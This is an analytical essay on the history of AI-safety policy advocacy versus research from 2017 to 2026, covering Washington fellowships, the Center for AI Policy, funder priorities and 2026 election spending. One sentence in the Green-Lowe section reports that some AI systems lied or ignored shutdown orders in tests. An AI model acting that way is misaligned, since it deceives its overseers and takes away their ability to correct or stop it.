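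Contact with legislators was also limited. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* reports that its author talked to roughly ten to twenty people in AI governance in 2023, and that the vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer. A few had, but about other subjects. This was a small, informal sample, but these people worked on AI governance, and Congress had been interested in AI for months. Many of them called this sort of work very important and very neglected, though it also carried the familiar risk of being done badly. The author then got approval from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and spent part of May and June meeting congressional offices.

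#### Why so unprepared?

That July, in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a reader of LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, asked why nobody had spent the previous decade preparing policy contacts, media training and material for the public. The reader, Ras1513, thought it seemed obvious in retrospect that these would matter, but several people replied that it had not been obvious beforehand.

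The most common explanation for the lack of ready policy requests was that there had been hardly anyone to write them. A former member of FHI's circle recalled that the institute had dozens of subjects that each deserved a whole organisation but might get a fifth of a junior person's time. Senior staff were busy with work that still looked more valuable, such as Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, which people at the United Nations had read. Another commenter pointed out that policy requests written in advance would have gone out of date every couple of years.

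A researcher at an AI company had expected the subject to become mainstream eventually and had planned to advise the people making important decisions, but was surprised by how quickly it happened. If the researcher had concretely expected such a sudden change, they would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance, instead of assuming that requests could grow bolder as more people were convinced.

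The change was foreseeable. Dan H, of the Center for AI Safety, said he had concluded during 2022 that interest in AI was about to surge, partly because well-connected people at a party were growing anxious about it. He cut back his technical research and began writing for wider audiences. He held one finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4. He got the timing right using evidence that was available to others, but he started only about a year before the surge.

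One commenter rejected the premise, arguing that twenty years of groundwork had succeeded. Since ChatGPT's release, newspapers had covered the risk sympathetically, polls had shown a receptive public, leading scientists had signed a statement on extinction, and the British government was paying for safety research. I find this persuasive about attention but much less so about policy, because sympathetic legislators still need specific proposals to vote on.

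### Influence without a brief

A commenter on the EA Forum made a harsher criticism, arguing that very few of the people who followed the career advice to Washington had chosen jobs suited to proposing policies to reduce existential risk. In the commenter's view, they had tried to be useful to the government and gain influence so that they could steer the conversation later, and almost nobody there was paid to think about how AI policy could affect the risk of catastrophe. The commenter called this one of the movement's worst mistakes, but admitted some doubt about whether this account was accurate.

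Another commenter replied that such jobs barely existed, and that a junior official can't create one. Now that governments were setting up AI teams, someone with a related post and good contacts could quickly join one and perhaps lead it. Buchanan had done roughly this when he moved from work on chips to work on the executive order. But the same commenter warned that an official who has spent years on other work, and hasn't thought in detail about what would prevent a disaster, may never make the switch.

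The best insider description came from someone who replied to Ras1513 after about eighteen months in Washington. This person knew 10 to 20 people fairly well who worked on AI policy full-time or were mainly motivated by it, and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022 and had ordinary jobs in government or think tanks. They tended to put the chance of extinction from AI between 0.5% and 10%, compared with 30% or more among the LessWrong users this person had in mind, so they gave more weight to policies that would do good even if no catastrophe was coming. The policy successes this person named were about chips.

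These accounts are compatible. Washington had a network of capable people, but few of them were working on the rules wanted by worried LessWrong readers. Some of what looked like drift was honest disagreement about how likely the worst outcomes were.

In a comment on *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue by habryka and OliviaJ, one sceptic of policy work stood by their pessimism about it from about 2018 to 2021. The main reason was that the sceptic knew of no policy that seemed to help, while effective altruists seemed keen to gain power without admitting to themselves that they had no ideas for using it. The sceptic minded less if those people knew they were carrying out half of a plan and leaving the other half to their future selves or colleagues, which is a fair description of what Flynn had proposed.

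The same sceptic admitted a mistake about governments, having believed that no development in AI would alarm many people before it was too late. ChatGPT and its successors had disproved this, but the sceptic still thought it quite likely that governments would do something catastrophically counterproductive within a few years. Another worry, which also applied to Flynn's plan, was that if thousands of young people gather influence and wait for a few respected thinkers to tell them how to use it, any error by those thinkers is multiplied.

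### The press finds the network

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. They came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had taken over the fellowship Open Philanthropy started in 2021. The three senators leading on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

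Critics made two main complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Others saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. Tim Stretton, of a government watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had specific policy interests.

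Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that Moskovitz and the grantees were not seeking money, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Both pointed out that other organisations had long paid for congressional fellows.

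The article established the connections well, but it did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor, and several offices said their fellows worked under senior staff. Still, some of the replies were weaker than they sounded. As late as August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written in a document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. Alstott had asked the people he emailed to keep his licensing plan and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether other unpublished plans were circulating.

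These suspicions resulted from the positioning strategy itself. Opponents can argue with a campaign group's published demands, but when someone takes an influential post and keeps quiet about policy until the time is right, opponents have to guess what that person wants, and they will often guess the worst. In 2022 Oliver Habryka raised a related objection to placing the movement's own people in office. The advice to hold back proposals was meant to protect the field's reputation, but in this case it probably damaged it somewhat.

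Four days later Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". In 2024 Cruz used the same connections to attack the Biden administration, and the Examiner was still reporting on them in 2026. The network therefore came to be seen as partisan, which Bergal had feared would result from policy projects. Nobody has shown that this was why the executive order was revoked, though, because Republicans had several other objections to it.

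The former member of FHI's circle had foreseen the quarrel with researchers like Raji. He recalled a discussion at FHI in about 2019 of the growing hostility between people who worked on AI ethics and those who worked on AI safety. He expected the hostility to explode once AI risk became mainstream, and suggested that each side visit the other's conferences and write papers in the other's language, but nobody had time to organise it.

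### Three causes of unreadiness

Flynn's advice to wait, the most obvious explanation, accounts for only part of the problem. Researchers could have followed it exactly and still drafted many licensing schemes by 2022. The advice better explains why so few people in AI governance had ever met a congressional staffer, and why those who had reached Washington arrived without a programme.

The belief in a sudden takeoff gives a different reason not to work on legislation. If AI goes from a curiosity to a superintelligence within weeks, the public will have no time to become alarmed and ask for laws, so writing them is wasted effort. Some people who replied to Ras1513 remembered an even older picture, in which a lone programmer builds the decisive system in a basement and regulating large companies would do little to stop him. Another commenter thought that most people worried about AI had once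 expected a sudden takeoff, but that this was less clearly true in recent years, and doubted that this expectation was the central cause.

This belief could also make waiting look less harmful than it was. In the toy model, when research has a one-in-four chance of success, waiting is worth 3 and acting at once is worth 2, provided that delay loses none of the policy's value. Somebody who expected no political opening before the takeoff would have assumed that delay lost almost nothing, and waited. If missing the opening of 2023 would lose half of the policy's value, waiting was worth only 1.5, and somebody just as cautious about the policy should have acted at once. But this belief can't be the full explanation either, because people who expected governments to be irrelevant until the last moment would hardly have spent years building careers in them.

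One EA Forum commenter put 90% of the blame on funders' aversion to risk, the subject of the 2022 dispute over policy grants. The commenter thought that funders knew too little about policy, especially outside America, and that they cited the lack of concrete proposals as a reason to put off engagement, even though engagement would have taught people to write better ones.

The chip controls give this explanation some support. Open Philanthropy had paid for a large centre whose researchers knew both the industry and the officials, and by 2022 the government had detailed work it could use. No centre of that size was designing rules for AI developers. The comparison is imperfect, because officials already wanted to restrict Chinese technology and nobody of Sullivan's rank was asking for AI licences. Still, it suggests that money and contacts could produce usable policy years before anyone had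 settled the large strategic questions.

None of the three causes quite explains another gap. In December 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* described a striking lack of interest, at least in its author's part of the community, in whether anyone should try to slow AI down. It argued that this was a misjudgement. People had reasons, such as the fear of losing an arms race, but they had often dismissed the idea before examining it. More grants would not have led researchers to write proposals they thought were not worth considering.

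Of the three, funders' caution seems to best explain why the organisations were missing, and the belief in unchanged politics seems to best explain the lack of urgency. Flynn's advice probably reinforced both. But better preparation might have changed less than the self-critics supposed. By the autumn of 2023, Alstott had a licensing plan, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had a framework for one, and Matheny had recommended licensing to a House committee, but Congress did not pass a licensing law.

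## The dispute over research and advocacy since 2024

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small organisation, was started in 2023 to ask Congress for such a law. It promoted a draft bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to obtain a licence and have independent auditors evaluate their models. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, was a lawyer who had worked on product-safety cases. CAIP ran out of money in 2025, and around the time it closed Green-Lowe published seven long posts arguing that people worried about AI were prioritising research over advocacy when they should do the reverse. Unlike Flynn, who had thought the field lacked answers, Green-Lowe thought it had plenty of usable ones but hardly anyone to take them to legislators.

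### What the Center for AI Policy did

With about ten staff, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years and briefed more than 150 of them at events. It also endorsed about a dozen bills. After CAIP closed, a former employee wrote that congressional offices had accepted its edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office wider powers. The former employee also said that "we don't really know" whether any of this reduced the danger.

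CAIP closed because most of the large funders turned it down, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it more than once. The former employee had set out to blame the closure on funders' hostility to advocacy. People who knew the funders then argued that CAIP's own mistakes mattered more, and the employee partly came to agree. CAIP had hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two of the founding team left early. The employee still thought that funders held advocacy to too high a standard, as the Long-Term Future Fund had in 2022, and that their methods favoured projects with quick, visible results.

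Nobody the employee consulted thought CAIP had done net harm. That is some evidence against the fear that a clumsy group would make the work harder for better ones, since CAIP made serious mistakes and still met with hundreds of staffers. But the people consulted were mostly sympathetic, and a staffer who came to dislike CAIP would have had little reason to tell them.

### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy

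Green-Lowe accepted that a new field needs research before it can recommend laws. He wrote that Gregor Mendel could hardly have argued for biodiversity laws while people still disputed what separates one species from another. But he believed that AI governance had passed this stage by 2025. Researchers understood why trained systems might pursue goals that nobody intended, and some of these systems had lied or ignored shutdown orders in tests. He concluded that the right level of regulation was above zero, whether superintelligence came in 2027 or 2047.

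The policies he considered safe were fairly modest. He thought somebody besides the chief executive, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, should have to check a billion-dollar model before its release, because the executive gains more from an early release than he loses from an accident. Green-Lowe estimated that CAIP's stricter scheme would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at $1 million a life.

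This calculation leaves out sign uncertainty. If the same law also had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster of that size, perhaps by moving development to a less careful country, its expected benefit would be zero. Green-Lowe answered several such worries. For example, he thought that no company would move its laboratories abroad to avoid an audit. He also asked critics to name a particular harm instead of appealing to uncertainty in general. His request is reasonable when the proposal is an audit rule, which can backfire in only a few ways. If such a rule is very probably good, the earlier toy model gives little reason to delay it.

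He also argued that the value of the movement's work on governance is roughly *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of its ideas and *P* is the power of its advocacy. If *P* is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. But *Q* can also be negative, and then stronger advocacy does more damage, which worried Flynn and Muehlhauser. Green-Lowe's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that the best existing ideas are clearly good.

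#### Counting researchers and advocates

To measure the imbalance, Green-Lowe went through the websites of American organisations and their employees' LinkedIn pages. He classified people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out technical safety researchers, recruiters, most professors and anyone in government. He estimated that there were the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, and was confident that the true ratio by his method was between 3 and 4.

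Some of his choices could have gone the other way, but they do not change the result much:

| Method | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Adding CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Crediting researchers with some part-time advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

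Green-Lowe made the last adjustment himself, assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as good at it as professionals. He did not publish the list of names because many of the organisations prefer to keep a low profile, so outsiders can't check how he classified each person. A bigger limitation is that he excluded government staff. He had a good reason, since officials are not supposed to lobby, but people who followed Flynn's advice into government are therefore in neither column.

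The ratio also does not show what the right balance is. Green-Lowe compared the field to a building site with five surveyors and one carpenter, where a sixth surveyor would add almost nothing. In Flynn's 2017 comparison, also to a building site, the framers had to wait for the foundation. Which comparison fits depends on whether the foundational research is finished, which a headcount cannot show.

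#### Eleven orphaned policies

As evidence that the field had enough ideas, Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in detail and taken to decision-makers. GovAI had suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise to share out any enormous profits and had sketched the brackets, but nobody had drafted a clause for a company's charter. Others had recommended compulsory insurance without settling how much a developer needs, which harms it covers, or who pays if a huge claim bankrupts the insurer. The list also included a crisis hotline with China and the waiver from competition law that Yglesias had wanted in 2022.

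CAIP learned things from drafting that it could not have learned from reading. People kept asking which department would run its proposed new office, so CAIP asked NIST, the standards institute, and learned that NIST did not regulate anyone and did not want to start. This supports the view of readers who told Flynn in 2017 that strategists would learn more from contact with institutions than from theory.

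Some of the eleven may have lacked advocates because people doubted they would help. One was strict liability, whose effect depends on whether AI improves gradually or in one jump. Another was a ban on some autonomous weapons, which Flynn had been unsure about. A third was easier visas for AI researchers, intended to widen America's lead over China. Muehlhauser objected that research subsidies might speed up AI, and the same objection applies to visas. One commenter thought researchers should propose far more policies than anyone drafts, because a few matter a great deal and some promising ones turn out to be harmful.

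#### The backgrounds of grantmakers

Green-Lowe argued that the imbalance arose because funders employed researchers, who understood research better and felt more comfortable with it. He looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Only one person clearly had several years' experience in politics or government that included persuading others to adopt a position. He counted that person as one expert in advocacy, five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with minor experience as 0.15 of an expert each, for a total of five. Using similar weights, he counted 19 researchers, nearly four for every expert in advocacy.

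The weights are arbitrary, and Green-Lowe's definition counts years of policy research at a Washington think tank as research only. The census also can't show whether grantmakers favoured research because they were researchers, or whether a funder that already believed in research hired people who could judge it. Green-Lowe had a strong reason to prefer the first explanation, since these funders had mostly rejected his group.

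Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025. One of its employees wrote in a forum comment that the organisation was keen on advocacy but had needed time to find staff who could assess it. American tax law is another obstacle to funding advocacy, because gifts to organisations that mainly lobby are not deductible and many foundations can't make them. The former CAIP employee guessed that direct advocacy got about $20 million of the roughly $800 million a year spent on AI safety, or 2.5%, but put the likely range at 1% to 15% because funders don't publish many of their policy grants.

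### The case for quiet work

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), had described Open Philanthropy's approach shortly before this in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He was still very uncertain how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them, so most of the AI funding went to training people and producing basic knowledge. Open Philanthropy's own staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies and left that to grantees, who sometimes wanted nearly opposite things.

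However, he was no longer neutral about regulation. In 2020 he had given tighter regulation as an example of a goal that might do good or harm, but now he wrote that the leading AI companies needed substantial guardrails and that grantees criticised those companies too rarely.

In December 2024 Muehlhauser agreed with the advocates that the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, "mostly behind-the-scenes". His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' own safety policies, the chip export controls, and some technical research. He concluded that public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

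Oliver Habryka replied that his best guess was that these efforts had done more harm than good, though he was not confident. He thought the export controls were feeding an arms race with China and that companies' voluntary policies had delayed real regulation. He also blamed Biden's executive order for making the subject partisan, because it mixed present harms with the risk of extinction. In his view, people who worked in private and could not state their real motives were more likely to make such mistakes.

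Muehlhauser's list shows that quiet work can produce results but not that the results are good, and he and Habryka disagreed about whether several of them were. Green-Lowe sided partly with Habryka on the executive order. He objected that its supporters had gone around Congress with a measure that only one party backed, and he thought it would have reduced the risk only slightly. He himself endorsed only bills with sponsors from both parties. Green-Lowe, the most committed advocate in this dispute, therefore agreed that careless policy work could backfire.

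Funding for work with conservatives was a related problem. Muehlhauser wrote that most people in the field were left of centre, which made work with conservatives especially urgent. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, had said that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars available and that good projects were scarcer than money. Habryka doubted this and thought the funders' choices had left them out of touch with people who could do the work.

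### After the Paris summit

The political setting changed in early 2025. At a summit in Paris, the successor to the one at Bletchley Park, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, argued that the methods of 2023 had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI, so they welcomed experts, who could add cautious advice to their explanations. By 2025 they believed they understood the subject. An aide could also learn from one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and many offices would then discount whatever the expert said.

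Leicht looked for other sources of influence and found few. Voters told pollsters they favoured safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Republicans associated such rules with Biden, while Democrats did little to defend them. An inexpensive, obscure measure can sometimes pass with quiet support from both parties, but safety rules were costly enough that one side could gain by attacking them.

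Leicht advised against simply renaming safety "security", because officials would notice that the same people wanted the same laws. He also warned against victories he thought would backfire, such as clumsy state laws or alliances with environmentalists against data centres. These would give opponents examples of bad regulation to hold against the movement, while doing little about the most dangerous systems. Flynn had feared that a bad law would be hard to reverse. Leicht described a new form of path dependence, in which passing a minor law makes a later, more important one harder to pass.

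Green-Lowe disputed the general argument for saving political capital. He concluded that waiting would not avoid opposition, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and at least one of them was bound to notice a serious safety bill whenever advocates proposed it. He also argued that advocates would improve only with practice. He is probably right that the companies would resist at any time, but Leicht was also concerned about undecided politicians, whose views can depend on which safety bill they see first.

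Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British group that had followed up some of Hilton's work, took a middle position in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She recommended trying to raise interest while also looking for policies that reduce the danger and truly serve another aim, such as preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on power or water systems. She also recommended drafting regulations that had no chance yet, so they would be ready after an incident or a change of government. Like Flynn, she wanted people to prepare for an opening, but by drafting regulations as well as building careers.

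### Political will in 2026

Around the middle of 2026, the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, restated the case for advocacy, arguing that political will was now a tighter bottleneck than research. The author admitted to having "skin in this game", since CeSIA does this kind of work, and told readers to discount the argument accordingly. The author cited a ratio of about 3.6 researchers for each advocate in American AI governance. This figure came from Green-Lowe in 2025, so it was already a year old and does not confirm his count. The author wanted one advocate for each researcher, or perhaps three.

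The new evidence came from meetings with officials, many of whom had never discussed the possibility of losing control of AI. CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that under 1% mentioned existential risk. The author accepted a reader's point that about 7% raised some form of loss of control, but suspected that some of the omissions were deliberate. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, had prepared a joint submission to a different consultation that named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it and wrote its own.

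The author used estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, to show how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the chance of AI taking over at about 45% if companies and governments make roughly their present effort. With a strong, enforced international agreement, he first put it at 7% and later at 19%, which lowered the estimated reduction in risk from 84% to 58%. Even the lower figure is large, but it is one person's judgement about two imagined futures. It also measures the value of getting an agreement, not how much another advocate would raise the chance of one.

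The post discusses several objections. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes superintelligence seriously but expects hasty government action to lock in bad rules. The author thought they disagreed mostly because Ball considers the danger much lower. Richard Ngo, who had criticised the lack of concrete proposals in 2023, warned that alarming people without telling them what to do can make things worse, because some will respond by racing or founding new AI companies. The author largely agreed but thought that advocates now had clear requests to make, such as proper enforcement of the EU's code of practice. One reader still doubted that existing safety practices were nearly good enough, in which case more research would be needed.

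### Money and the midterm elections

By then advocacy had new sources of money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, held more than $50 million in April. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. The former CAIP employee had guessed that all direct advocacy received that much in a year. Public First Action also had ties to three super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

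Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side of the dispute, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. In July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), safety groups were still far behind the industry in fundraising. Three months later, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that safety groups had become a major source of campaign money.

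The results were poor for the industry. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of them. Across the twelve races, the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI money because they combine two industries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, likewise found that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost.

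It is less clear that voters endorsed AI safety. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres played a large part in the election that gave Democrats control of Congress. People who object to a nearby data centre may not care whether auditors test the models inside it. The result of a Democratic primary in New York was just as ambiguous. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, who supported strict safety rules, and he lost to Micah Lasher. But according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Lasher had also co-sponsored the state's AI safety bill and wanted to pause the building of data centres. Leicht had advised the movement not to ally with opponents of data centres, but by late 2026 theirs was among the most popular causes it could join.

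The new money did not reach everyone. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wrote in late November that grassroots groups were still badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and could put more money to use within weeks. Gates had founded such a group, and most of the organisations in the post wrote their own descriptions, so the post is partly an appeal for donations. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was supporting Redwood Research, a technical safety group, with a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and wrote that it depended on two stock-market listings. If so, campaigns to restrain AI companies may come to rely on those companies' share prices.

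That dependence makes it harder to claim neutrality. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in September, Crozier (2026) traced the backing of several groups that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. As Leicht had predicted, a hostile official now has an easy reason to ignore such groups' warnings, even though the funding doesn't make them false.

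### Which premises of 2017 remain

Flynn could assume that most governments were paying little attention to advanced AI, but that is no longer true. The head of CeSIA counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Hashim and Irwin reported that a new American body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October 2026, asked for a report on the risks and ordered work on an incident-reporting system. Silence can no longer keep the subject off the agenda, though many officials still know little about the risks that most worry advocates.

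The assumption that there was time to wait has also largely gone. Green-Lowe calculated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with overwhelming support might produce working rules by October 2027. Since that support did not exist and might take three years to build, 2030 was more realistic. Someone who expects superintelligence before then can't plan on a decade of research followed by a decade of promotion. Short timelines also make it less useful to start working up through the civil service, but people who began in 2017 may now be senior enough to influence policy.

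Doubt about which policies to ask for has narrowed. People in the field still disagree about export controls and how far to slow AI down, but far fewer object to outside testing of the most capable models. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would require such systems to undergo government evaluation before release. In 2017, Flynn could name only one measure that a legislature could easily have voted on, which was funding for safety research.

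Fear of partisanship has grown. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for spreading "doom" about AI. The head of CeSIA argued that silence can't prevent a split that has already happened. But advocates can still make the split worse, and the Democrats' victory gives them an incentive to do so, because working with one party may now be the quickest way to pass a safety bill. Green-Lowe's answer was to recruit Republican sponsors and staff, and to give each advocate about four hours' training in avoiding partisan language. The training takes little time, but a Republican who sponsors such a bill has to go against an administration that treats the bill's supporters as opponents.
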